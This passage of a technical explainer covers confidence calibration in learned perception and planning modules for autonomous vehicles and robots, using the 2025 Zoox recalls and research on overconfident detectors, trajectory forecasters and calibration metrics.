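# Calibration and overstated confidence in learned perception and planning modules

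## What does a module's confidence score claim?

Self-driving cars, drones and robots use learned modules, which are software trained on data instead of programmed with hand-written rules. For example, one module finds pedestrians in a camera image, and another forecasts where a nearby car will be in a few seconds. Many of these modules attach a confidence score to each output. The score, usually between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the output is correct or that a chosen action will succeed. Calibration is how closely these scores match how often the outputs are correct or the actions succeed. If a module gives a large set of outputs 80% confidence, it is calibrated if about 80% of them are correct and overconfident if only 60% are.

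In 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled the driving software in 270 vehicles because it could be overconfident about another car's movement. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox's defect notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety), describes a car that edges out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops. A Zoox vehicle travelling above 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the Zoox vehicle's lane, plan its own path on that basis, and then have too little time to avoid a collision.

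The fault became known on 8 April 2025, when an empty robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas without injuring anyone. Zoox paused all its driverless operations. Two days later, after simulation and analysis, the company concluded that the condition occurs only above 40 mph, and it resumed driverless service in areas where speeds stay below that. It confirmed a root cause and began testing a software update on 11 April, and reported the crash to NHTSA on 13 April. By 17 April, before the formal recall, every Zoox vehicle on public roads ran the new version. Zoox dated its recall report 1 May, but NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), the letter acknowledging the recall, gives the date as 25 April.

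Zoox also published an account on its website, which Fox Business quoted in *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. The robotaxi predicted that the passenger car would keep driving, so it slowed and steered right. The car stopped, and the robotaxi braked hard too late. Steering right would presumably have taken the robotaxi behind the car if it had kept moving, but the car stayed in the shoulder lane, according to a longer quotation in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025). The website describes the car as "quickly approaching", while the filing describes it as creeping forward, and Zoox did not reconcile the two.

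Zoox also did not state how its software produced the prediction, what number (if any) went with it, or how the planner used that number. It described the remedy only as a software update. The role of speed is also unclear. The prediction may get worse above 40 mph, or it may be just as bad at 30 mph, where the vehicle still has time to recover. NHTSA summarised the defect as an "inaccurate prediction", dropping the word "confident", but the confidence affects how much harm a wrong forecast can do. A wrong forecast at 60% can do little harm if the planner keeps room for the other 40%, whereas at 99% the planner has hardly any numerical reason to keep room.

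### From detection to plan

Most self-driving software splits the work into stages. A detector finds objects in the raw sensor data and labels them. A tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates its position and speed. A forecaster predicts where each tracked object will go, and a planner uses those predictions to choose the vehicle's path.

Uncertainty estimates are often lost between modules. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that trackers typically pass forecasters only the most likely state of each object, without an estimate of the tracking error. The forecaster then treats its input as certain, and its predictions are often overconfident. If a prediction is too narrow, the planner can treat space as free when it isn't. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*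 (2021) makes the same point about object classes. If a detector gives 55% to "cyclist" and 45% to "pedestrian" but passes on only the label "cyclist", the forecaster assumes typical cyclist motion, and its output doesn't reflect the 45% score for "pedestrian".

*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that most forecasting models still train on clean annotated tracks, although real trackers jitter, miss detections and mistake neighbouring people for one another.

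Software can pass confidence scores on to the planner. The documentation of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, describes a message that contains, for each object, an existence probability, class probabilities, a measure of spread for its position, and up to ten predicted paths with a confidence for each. Developers must then decide how the planner uses these values. One option is a cut-off. Autoware's *Out of Lane* documents a planning module that checks for collisions where the vehicle's path overlaps another lane, and one setting is the minimum confidence a predicted path needs to be included in the check. If the minimum is 0.2, the module ignores a path with a confidence of 0.19, however severe a collision on that path would be.

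Autoware's *behavior path avoidance module* has another setting, a threshold for how long the planner keeps an obstacle in its calculations after the recognition software loses it. Keeping the obstacle helps when recognition is unstable but leaves phantom obstacles behind. With the threshold at zero, according to the manual, "the recognition result is 100% trusted", so an obstacle that flickers out of the detections also disappears from the plan. Unless the system includes a monitor, a component that judges at run time whether the vehicle may use another component's output, the planner treats the upstream result as fact.

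### Naming the event

A confidence score of 0.9 can be interpreted only if we know which event it refers to. For example, a driving system could assign 0.9 to several different statements about a pedestrian at the kerb.

The score for "this box holds a pedestrian" is a class probability, and it usually assumes that the detected object exists. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::DetectedItemHeader Struct Reference*, part of the specification of a data format for driving simulation, defines existence probability as the estimated probability that a detected item really exists, "not based on history". Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::DetectedMovingObject::CandidateMovingObject Struct Reference* puts class probabilities in a separate field, where they must sum to one over the candidate classes and are conditional on the object existing. If the existence probability is 0.6 and the class probability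 for "pedestrian" is 0.9, the probability that a pedestrian is really there is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so a reader who sees only the 0.9 will greatly overestimate it.

A detector can be nearly certain of an object's class and still place its box badly, so confidence in the class is different from confidence that the box is within half a metre of the true position. Some sensors report the two separately. ROS's *ContinentalArs548Object*, a message format for an automotive radar, has one field for existence, eight for classes and others for the spread of the position. Converting that spread into a probability requires specifying which error must stay within what limit. If the errors along and across the road are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, the error across the road is within half a metre 68% of the time. The straight-line distance between the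 box and the true position is within half a metre only 39% of the time, which is the figure Ivanovic and colleagues use for one standard deviation in the plane.

"This track exists" is a claim about an object over time, so it depends on the history that the simulation format excludes from its existence probability. A failure to maintain a track led to a second Zoox recall three weeks after the first. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco on 8 May and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could resume travel without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it, and it had updated the software by 21 May. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would not have helped, because it needs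 a track to make a forecast about the rider.

The statement behind the Las Vegas crash, "That car will take this path," is the hardest to define. ROS's *PredictedPath*, the message format for a forecast in Autoware, has a confidence field whose only comment gives its range, 0.0 to 1.0, and not the event it refers to. The number could be the probability that the car stays within a metre of the path for the whole forecast, that it makes the same turn at any speed, or only that it follows this path more closely than the others on the list. No real car follows a predicted line exactly, so without a tolerance and a time span nobody can check whether a forecast with a confidence of 0.9 came true.

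The claim "my plan will succeed" is about the outcome of the vehicle's or robot's own actions. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied this kind of confidence in learned robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. Training fits such a policy's probabilities to the next action, so a robot can make a series of high-probability movements and still drop a cup it was told to move. Zollo and Zemel therefore test how well the action probability works as a stand-in for the probability of task success.

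Stand-ins like this are common, and they can be useful if people remember that they are stand-ins. Da Silva Martins and colleagues needed a position error for each detection but had only a confidence score *s* and the size of the box, so they set the variance along the box's width *W* to roughly *W*²/*s*. A score near 1 gives a standard deviation of about one box width, and a score of 0.25 doubles it. The formula turns a detection score into a position error in metres, but they warn against reading the result as a calibrated estimate. It gives an ordering, in which a lower score means a broader spread.

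### Calibration

Once the event has a name, one can compare the number with the world. Let *C* be the confidence that a module reports and let *Y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zollo and Zemel give the standard definition of a perfectly calibrated predictor:

P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*, for every *c* between 0 and 1.

In words: collect all the cases in which the module reported *c*, and the event should have happened in a fraction *c* of them. Take 200 cars at driveways for which a forecaster reported an 80% chance of pulling out. If 160 pull out, the forecaster is calibrated at 80%. If 120 do, the observed frequency is 60%, and the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points. (Metrics such as expected calibration error average gaps of this kind over all values of *c*.)

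Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single failure can't refute it. A calibrated forecaster that reports 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. The Las Vegas collision alone does not establish overconfidence in this sense, and Zoox published no count of the driveway encounters in which the same prediction came true. The company may well have had such evidence from its simulations.

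The other consequence is that the definition groups cases only by the reported number. Suppose a forecaster assigns 80% confidence to 1,000 predictions, 900 about ordinary traffic and 100 about cars creeping out of driveways. If 750 of the ordinary predictions and 50 of the driveway predictions are correct, the total is 800 and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 80%, even though it is right only half the time at driveways.

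### Sharpness, or why the average rate is not enough

Calibration is also easy to achieve without distinguishing one case from another. Suppose 1,000 cars are waiting at driveways and 300 of them will pull out. A forecaster that reports 30% for every car is perfectly calibrated, but the planner can't use its forecasts to tell which cars are more likely to pull out. The forecasts lack sharpness, the degree to which confidences differ from the average rate.

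Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless slowdown carries a penalty of 1 and failing to slow for a car that pulls out carries a penalty of either 5 or 20. The planner slows whenever the reported probability that the car will pull out gives slowing the lower expected penalty. That threshold is 1/6 if the penalty for failing to slow is 5, and 1/21 if it is 20.

| Forecaster | Reported probability of pulling out | What happens | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
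|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 30% for all 1,000 | 300 pull out | 700 | 700 |
| Sharp and calibrated | 90% for 250, 10% for 750 | 225 and 75 pull out | 400 | 700 |
| Sharp and overconfident | 99% for 250, 1% for 750 | 225 and 75 pull out | 400 | 1,525 |

A sharper forecast helps the planner only when it changes a decision. Given only the average rate, the planner must treat all cars alike, so it slows for every one, 700 times unnecessarily. The sharp, calibrated forecaster lets it slow for 250 cars and drive past the rest, which reduces the total penalty to 400 even though 75 of the cars it passes pull out. If the penalty for a miss is 20, a 10% risk is already too high, so the planner slows for every car again and the advantage disappears.

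The overconfident forecaster sorts the cars exactly as well as the calibrated one, but the probabilities it reports are wrong. When the penalty for a miss is 5, this error doesn't add to the total penalty. When the penalty is 20, the error more than doubles the total, because a reported 1% falls below the planner's threshold and the true 10% does not. The harm here comes from overconfidence that a car will stay put, whereas in Las Vegas it came from overconfidence that a car would move. In both cases the planner follows a sensible rule, but the number it receives leads to a bad result.

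### Randomness and lack of knowledge

A forecaster may report a probability of 50% for two different reasons. The outcome may still be undecided, as when a driver at the mouth of a driveway has not yet made up her mind. Even a perfect model of everything the sensors can detect could not predict with certainty what she will do. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Alternatively, the model may not have learned enough to predict well, perhaps because its training data included few cars that creep forward and then stop. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. More data would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but the planner can allow for it by leaving more room or driving more slowly.

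The line between chance and missing information depends on what the system measures. Open Simulation Interface, for example, includes a field for the direction of a pedestrian's head, for use in behaviour prediction. Whether she steps off the kerb may appear random in a forecaster's data without that field, but be partly predictable with it.

Trajectory forecasters also face uncertainty about the present, because the tracker knows only roughly where people are. Much forecasting research has focused on representing many possible futures, and Da Silva Martins and colleagues point out that this work generally assumes the observed past is clean and complete. Their own method also accounts for uncertainty about which person is which. If two pedestrians stand two metres apart and the tracker cannot tell which of them it has been following, giving each equal weight puts the estimated position midway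 between them, where nobody is standing. This ambiguity alone contributes a standard deviation of one metre along the line that joins them. A forecaster that receives only the midpoint has no indication that it may be a metre off, but one that also receives the spread does.

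## Where do confidence scores come from, and why are they often too high?

A module calculates its own confidence scores, and every method of calculating them leaves out some kinds of uncertainty. A class score, for example, only compares the candidate classes with one another, so it can be high even when the object belongs to none of them. Training often raises the scores further, because the usual training objective keeps improving as a network gives higher scores to answers that are already correct.

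### Class scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into positive numbers that sum to one:

*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The largest of these numbers serves as the confidence. Many detectors instead apply the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), to each class separately. Both methods require only a few exponentials per object, so they add almost no run time.

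Suppose the logits for car, cyclist and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "car" a score of 94%. It gives the same score if the logits are −6, −9 and −10, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Three very low logits may well mean that the object is none of the three, but softmax discards that information. A sigmoid keeps it and would give "car" a score of 98% in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

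In *Probabilistic Approach for Road-Users Detection* (2021), Melotti, Lu and colleagues trained six networks to classify cars, cyclists and pedestrians, then tested them on a piece of vegetation. All six assigned it to one of the three classes with confidences from 91.5% to 99.98%, when a score near one third would have been sensible. This was a single object, but they report similar behaviour for seated people, trees and poles. Mistakes on familiar classes can also score high. In *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception* (2022), Melotti, Premebida and colleagues found that softmax scores on two driving datasets, KITTI and Lyft, clustered near 0 and 1, with high values for wrong detections as well as right ones. The logits used to compute those scores were spread much more smoothly.

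More recent detectors have the same problem. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector and a LiDAR (laser scanner) detector on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The average gap between confidence and the share of correct detections was 8.6 percentage points for the camera and 15.5 for the LiDAR, and they describe the uncorrected scores as overconfident. On a stricter measure, where a box earns full credit only if its centre is exactly right and none if it is two metres off, the gap rose to 27.2 points for the camera but only to 17.4 for the LiDAR. The camera's scores were therefore better calibrated than the LiDAR's for an object's approximate position, but worse for its exact position.

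The scores a detector gives to classes other than its top choice also matter for forecasting. In *Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors*, Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp (2025) tested a range of calibration methods on three LiDAR detectors. One combination of methods gave the best calibration for both the top class and the others on two of the detectors. On the third, DSVT-Pillar, the same method could not calibrate both at once.

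### Variances and predicted paths

A detector can also output a variance σ² for each coordinate of a box. During training, the true coordinate *x*₀ is available, and the network adjusts its estimate *x* and its variance to minimise

(*x* − *x*₀)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

This is the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve, apart from a constant. A larger variance shrinks the first term and increases the second. If the error has a typical size *e*, the loss is lowest at σ² = *e*², so the network learns to output the size of error it made on similar training examples. The variance therefore rises under conditions such as distance, blur or partial cover, if they made errors larger in training.

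Predicting variances adds little computation at run time. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) added only one linear layer to a network that locates runway corners in a landing aircraft's camera image, so that it also predicts variances for the corners. They report that the variances were well calibrated on their runway images, but they expect this only on data to which the network generalises well. They warn that on other data the network may be highly confident and severely wrong.

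(The ½ in front of the logarithm matters. Valentin and colleagues print their loss without it, which would put the minimum at half the correct variance and make each standard deviation about 29% too small. Given their good results, this is probably a misprint.)

*Can We Trust You?* (2019) treated the box uncertainties of a LiDAR driving detector as uncalibrated and fitted a correction afterwards. Seven years later, Beemelmanns and colleagues found learned variances that were too small at some confidence levels and too large at others.

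Trajectory forecasters often use the same loss in two dimensions, with a bell curve for each future position. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) trained the forecaster Social-LSTM on recordings of real crowds to predict pedestrians' positions over the next 4.8 seconds from 3.2 seconds of observation. They then counted how often the true position fell within one, two and three standard deviations of the forecast, and repeated the test with two other training losses. The percentages below are calculated from their averages over four scenes.

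| Region around the forecast | Should contain | Usual likelihood loss | Likelihood plus distance penalty | Their proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 54% | 74% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 78% | 92% | 83% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 89% | 96% | 94% |

When trained with the usual loss, the forecaster produces an inner region that is too wide and outer regions that are too narrow. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues call the forecaster overconfident, which is consistent with their results at two and three standard deviations but not at one. The outer regions are the important ones for a planner, because it uses them to decide where a pedestrian will almost certainly not be. The forecaster predicts that 1% of pedestrians will be outside the largest region, but about 11% are.

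The "distance penalty" variant adds a term to the loss for the distance between forecast and truth, measured in standard deviations. A network can reduce this term by predicting better or by widening the spread, and the resulting forecasts are mostly underconfident. The proposed loss compares the whole distribution of these distances with the one a correct bell curve would produce. All three columns use the same architecture, so the choice of loss alone can turn a forecaster from overconfident to underconfident.

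One bell curve is a poor description of a car that may turn left or right. For such cases a forecaster lists several paths and gives each a weight:

*p*(position) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × (bell curve around path *k*)

The weights *w*ₖ typically come from a softmax over the listed paths, and one run of the network produces all of them. Like class scores, they add up to 100% even if the correct outcome isn't listed. For example, the list for a car at a driveway may contain only "turns left" and "turns right" when the car is about to stop.

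### Existence from frame to frame

A tracker can keep a running probability that each object exists and update it with every new frame. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*):

odds after the frame = odds before × *P*(detector's report if the object exists) / *P*(same report if it does not)

Each detection raises the odds and each miss lowers them. The update takes one multiplication per object per frame. But multiplying in this way assumes that the detector's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one frame doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely.

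Suppose the odds start even, and each frame would on its own justify a probability of 0.7. Each frame then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. After ten frames, which take one second at ten frames per second, the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,784 to 1, and the probability is 0.9998.

Suppose the "pedestrian" may be a life-size figure printed on the back of a bus. A network that mistakes the picture for a person in the first of ten frames will very likely make the same mistake in the other nine, because neither the picture nor the network has changed. If all ten detections share one cause, the last nine add no information, and the combined confidence should still be 0.7.

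Among 1,000 tracks of this kind, 300 would be phantoms, while a reported probability of 0.9998 implies fewer than one. The detector is perfectly calibrated in every single frame, and the overconfidence comes entirely from the multiplication. Real frames usually fall between full independence and full dependence. If the ten frames provide as much information as two independent ones, the correct probability is 0.84, and if they provide as much as three, it is 0.93. A developer can give repeated frames less weight, but the right discount depends on why the detector makes its mistakes, which the scores don't show.

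Missed detections compound in the same way. Suppose the detector reports an object in 90% of frames when one is there and in 10% when none is. Each miss then divides the odds that an object is there by nine, so six misses in a row lower the probability from 0.9998 to less than 0.01. If a parked van hid a pedestrian during those six frames, all six misses had the same cause, but the tracker counted them as six independent pieces of evidence that nobody was there.

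### Ensembles, dropout and feature density

The scores above come from one network with fixed weights, so they contain no direct measure of how much the answer depends on accidents of training. An ensemble provides one. Developers train *M* networks from different random starting points and average their outputs:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_M) / *M*

If five networks all output 0.99 for an ordinary car, their average is also 0.99. If they output 0.99, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for an odd-looking object, the average is only 0.6, and the disagreement is a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. Disagreement does not reveal errors that all the networks share. Dropout sampling aims for the same effect with a single network by running it many times, each time with a new random selection of connections switched off.

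Both methods multiply the computation. Melotti, Lu and colleagues used 300 runs per object in their dropout test. If each run took 20 milliseconds, doing them in sequence would take six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. Dropout sampling and the other common remedies they tried still gave overconfident scores to most of the unfamiliar objects in that test.

Beemelmanns and colleagues used a more realistic six ensemble members and six dropout runs, and found no benefit. The camera detector's average gap rose from 8.6 points to 9.1 with the ensemble and 9.5 with dropout. For position estimates, the average gap between the share of true positions that an interval should contain and the share it did contain was 29 points when the spread came from the ensemble and 4.4 when it came from a learned variance.

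The cause seems to be how the software merges boxes. Each run produces its own set of boxes, and the software must match those that belong to the same object. In scenes full of traffic cones and barriers, it often merged neighbouring objects, which also reduced the detector's accuracy. The result is therefore evidence against adding an ensemble to a crowded detection task without adapting it. It is weaker evidence against averaging itself, because an image classifier has no boxes to match.

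A way to look for unfamiliar objects with less computation is to examine the network's internal features. In the detectors of Beemelmanns and colleagues, a list of 256 numbers represents each candidate object. They fitted a probability density *q* to the lists for correct detections in the training data. At run time, log *q* is high for candidates that resemble those detections and low for others. This needs only one run of the detector, plus 9 milliseconds for a batch of 300 on a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.6 milliseconds with a simpler density model that did almost as well. A familiar-looking object can still be ambiguous, so the density is not a probability of being right, and they use it to adjust the detector's scores, not to replace them.

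### How training raises confidence

Most work on overconfidence in neural networks starts from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper compares LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points, against 4.9 for LeNet. On most of the paper's image and text datasets, the gap was between 4 and 10 points.

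One explanation for overconfidence is the training loss. Classifiers usually train on the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. A large network can eventually classify almost every training example correctly, and from then on the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to raise its confidence.

For example, suppose a two-class network gets every training example right with a logit of 2, which a sigmoid turns into a confidence of 88%. Doubling every logit raises the confidence to 98% and cuts the training loss from 0.127 to 0.018 per example, without changing any answers. If the network is right on 88% of new examples, it was perfectly calibrated before the doubling, with an average loss of 0.37 on those examples. After the doubling, the loss on each mistake rises from 2.1 to 4.0, and the average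 loss rises to 0.50. The training loss doesn't reflect this increase because the network makes no mistakes on the training data.

When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network, the likelihood on test images got worse late in training while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone who stops training when accuracy peaks will therefore tend to choose an overconfident network.

Guo and colleagues also varied the networks' design. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, and so were networks with batch normalization, a technique that keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. Calibration improved as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even past the point where accuracy was best. That fits the explanation, because large weights produce large logits. Still, they wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for these factors.

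The same argument applies to learned variances. If a network fits its training boxes to within 20 cm but misses by 40 cm on new streets, it still predicts the standard deviation of 20 cm that it learned in training. Its one-standard-deviation interval, which should contain 68% of true positions, then contains about 38%.

### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, can make predictions with almost total confidence on inputs unlike any in their training data. A ReLU is a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

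The proof multiplies an input *x* by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, α*x* eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and unless two logits change at the same rate, one logit's lead over the others grows without limit. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, the confidence is 99.3% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 20. Confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant, which only increases the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence.

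The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to camera images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The vegetation that six networks mistook for a road user was an ordinary object within the normal pixel range, so the theorem doesn't explain its high scores. One possible explanation is the softmax comparison between three wrong classes. The theorem may be more relevant to modules that take distances or speeds as inputs, although roads and physics limit those too.

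Not every classifier is highly confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which measure how close an input is to stored examples, give nearly equal scores to all classes when the input is far enough from those examples. For standard networks, they propose training the network to score all classes about equally on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score dominates the others far from the training data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

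### Wrong labels and overlapping boxes

Label errors can make a network underconfident or overconfident. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and the network cannot memorise them, the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 95%, even for clear objects, so the network becomes underconfident. A large network can memorise the wrong labels and learn to assign them high confidence too. Consistent errors are worse. If annotators always label shop-window mannequins as pedestrians, the network learns high confidence in a wrong answer, and a test set with the same labels will not reveal the error.

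There is little direct evidence on how noisy labels affect calibration. The closest comes from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which included a family of image classifiers first trained on billions of social-media hashtags, a very noisy kind of label. At a given accuracy, these classifiers were worse calibrated than similar networks trained on ordinary labels. SimCLR, a family whose first stage of training used no labels, was also worse calibrated, so label noise can't be the whole reason.

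Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for one object. A filter called non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes its close neighbours. The surviving score tends to be too high because it is the largest of several estimates. If five boxes have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.06 on average. The errors of neighbouring boxes are far from independent, so the real effect is presumably smaller.

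The filter also works in the opposite direction. Only one box per object can count as correct, so every duplicate is a false detection, and removing duplicates raises the share of correct boxes. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) connects the two problems and proposes a calibration that accounts for the overlap between boxes. Miscalibration can also occur without filtering. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two detectors of a type that assigns one internal candidate to each object and was designed to work without the filter, and both were still poorly calibrated.

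### Newer networks, and confidence that is too low

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would worsen as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the convolutions of older image networks, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, larger networks were more accurate but still slightly worse calibrated. Pre-training on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million made no consistent difference. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they have not isolated the reason.

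These results come from classifying photographs and don't necessarily apply to a detector on the road. The six networks that misclassified vegetation included a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, and both gave their wrong answer a score of at least 91.5%, so good calibration on familiar classes doesn't guarantee sensible scores for an unfamiliar object. The two detectors that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested also use a transformer to produce their boxes, so a detector with a newer architecture can still be poorly calibrated.

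Some recent driving modules are close to well calibrated. *CoSel* (2026) presents a system that can combine a vehicle's own detections with those of roadside sensors and the plans of other vehicles. On 5,962 frames, its existence probabilities were off by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points on average, and its weights for predicted paths by 0.8 to 1.3. The system also estimates the risk that a trajectory leads to a collision. These estimates were too high in the middle of the range, where a predicted risk of 65% corresponded to an observed 46%, and too low at the bottom. Among trajectories with a predicted risk of zero, 7.1% hit another road user when the system used only the vehicle's own detections, and 2.4% did when it used all sources. This error matters more than the larger one in the middle because a planner is most likely to choose trajectories with zero predicted risk.

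When there are only two possible outcomes, underconfidence about one is overconfidence about the other. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tested networks that estimate from camera images whether a small robot car will stay safe. Before correction, the networks were typically underconfident below 0.5 and overconfident above it, so their scores were too extreme in both halves of the range. For example, a network that reports a 10% chance of safety when the true figure is 20% is underconfident about "safe" and overconfident about "unsafe" by the same ten points.

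Underconfidence, where a forecast is wider than its errors justify, can also harm a planner's performance. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) tested a robot planner among pedestrians with deliberately miscalibrated modules. Overconfident pedestrian forecasts led to much worse estimates of collision risk. But in a dense crowd, the robot's success rate fell from 95.4% with one underconfident module to 67.3% when both the forecasts and the robot's position estimate were underconfident. The paper attributes this drop to probability dilution. As a forecast spreads over a wider area, less probability falls on any one spot, so the calculated risk of a collision there can fall as the information gets worse.

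## How is confidence compared with outcomes and corrected?

To check a detector's confidence scores, an evaluator runs the detector on images in which people have marked every object, then counts how often the boxes at each score are right. The evaluator can use the same counts to work out how much to adjust the scores.

### Counting correct boxes

The evaluator first matches predicted boxes to labelled objects of the same class. Fit is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The evaluator goes through the predicted boxes from highest to lowest score and counts a box as correct if its IoU with an unmatched object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Every other box is a false detection, including a second box on an object that has already been matched.

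A small difference in fit can change whether a detection counts as correct. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows a street image with boxes on two cars, one with an IoU of 0.74 and the other with 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, the second box counts as an error, just as a box around an empty patch of road would.

The evaluator then sorts the boxes into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of boxes that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs *n*ₖ in each bin:

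ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |share correct in bin *k* − average confidence in bin *k*|

ECE was designed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) proposed a version for detectors, D-ECE, in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. It replaces the share of correct answers with precision, the fraction of reported boxes that match an object.

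Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 540 of those (90%) are correct. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.60, and 200 of those (50%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and the fraction correct are 0.05 and 0.10. Weighting each gap by its share of the boxes gives a D-ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

D-ECE doesn't measure how well a correct box fits. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania therefore introduced localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (2023). LaECE compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. They calculate it for each class and then average over the classes, so that cars don't outweigh cyclists. If the correct boxes in the example have an average IoU of 0.8 in the first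 group and 0.7 in the second, the targets fall to 0.72 and 0.35, and LaECE is about 0.24.

A detector with a LaECE of zero would thus report a confidence of 0.72 where the probability of a correct box is 0.90. Kuzucu and colleagues also use a variant, LaECE₀, which has no IoU threshold and compares confidence with average IoU alone. The ideal confidence score for the badly fitted box on the second car is 0.48 under LaECE₀.

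### What the different scores reward

Two older measures do not use bins. The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a false one. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(*c*) over correct boxes and −log(1 − *c*) over false ones. Lower is better for both. The table shows both measures for the 1,000 boxes with three sets of scores.

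| Scores reported | D-ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 600 boxes, 0.60 for 400 | 0.070 | 0.160 | 0.493 |
| 0.74 for all 1,000 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.573 |
| 0.90 for 600 boxes, 0.50 for 400 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.472 |

D-ECE is zero even when every box gets the average precision of 0.74 as its score. The other two measures are worse for these scores, which have no sharpness, than for the original overconfident ones. Both are lowest, on average, when each score equals the true probability, and both fall further when a detector separates good boxes from bad ones, so they reward sharpness as well as calibration. However, a Brier score of 0.154 could result from either poor calibration or difficult images.

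The Brier score and the log-likelihood also penalize extreme mistakes differently. A false box with a confidence of 0.9999 adds almost 1, the maximum, to the sum behind the Brier score. It adds 9.2 to the sum behind the log-likelihood, where the penalty has no upper limit.

### Objects the detector never reported

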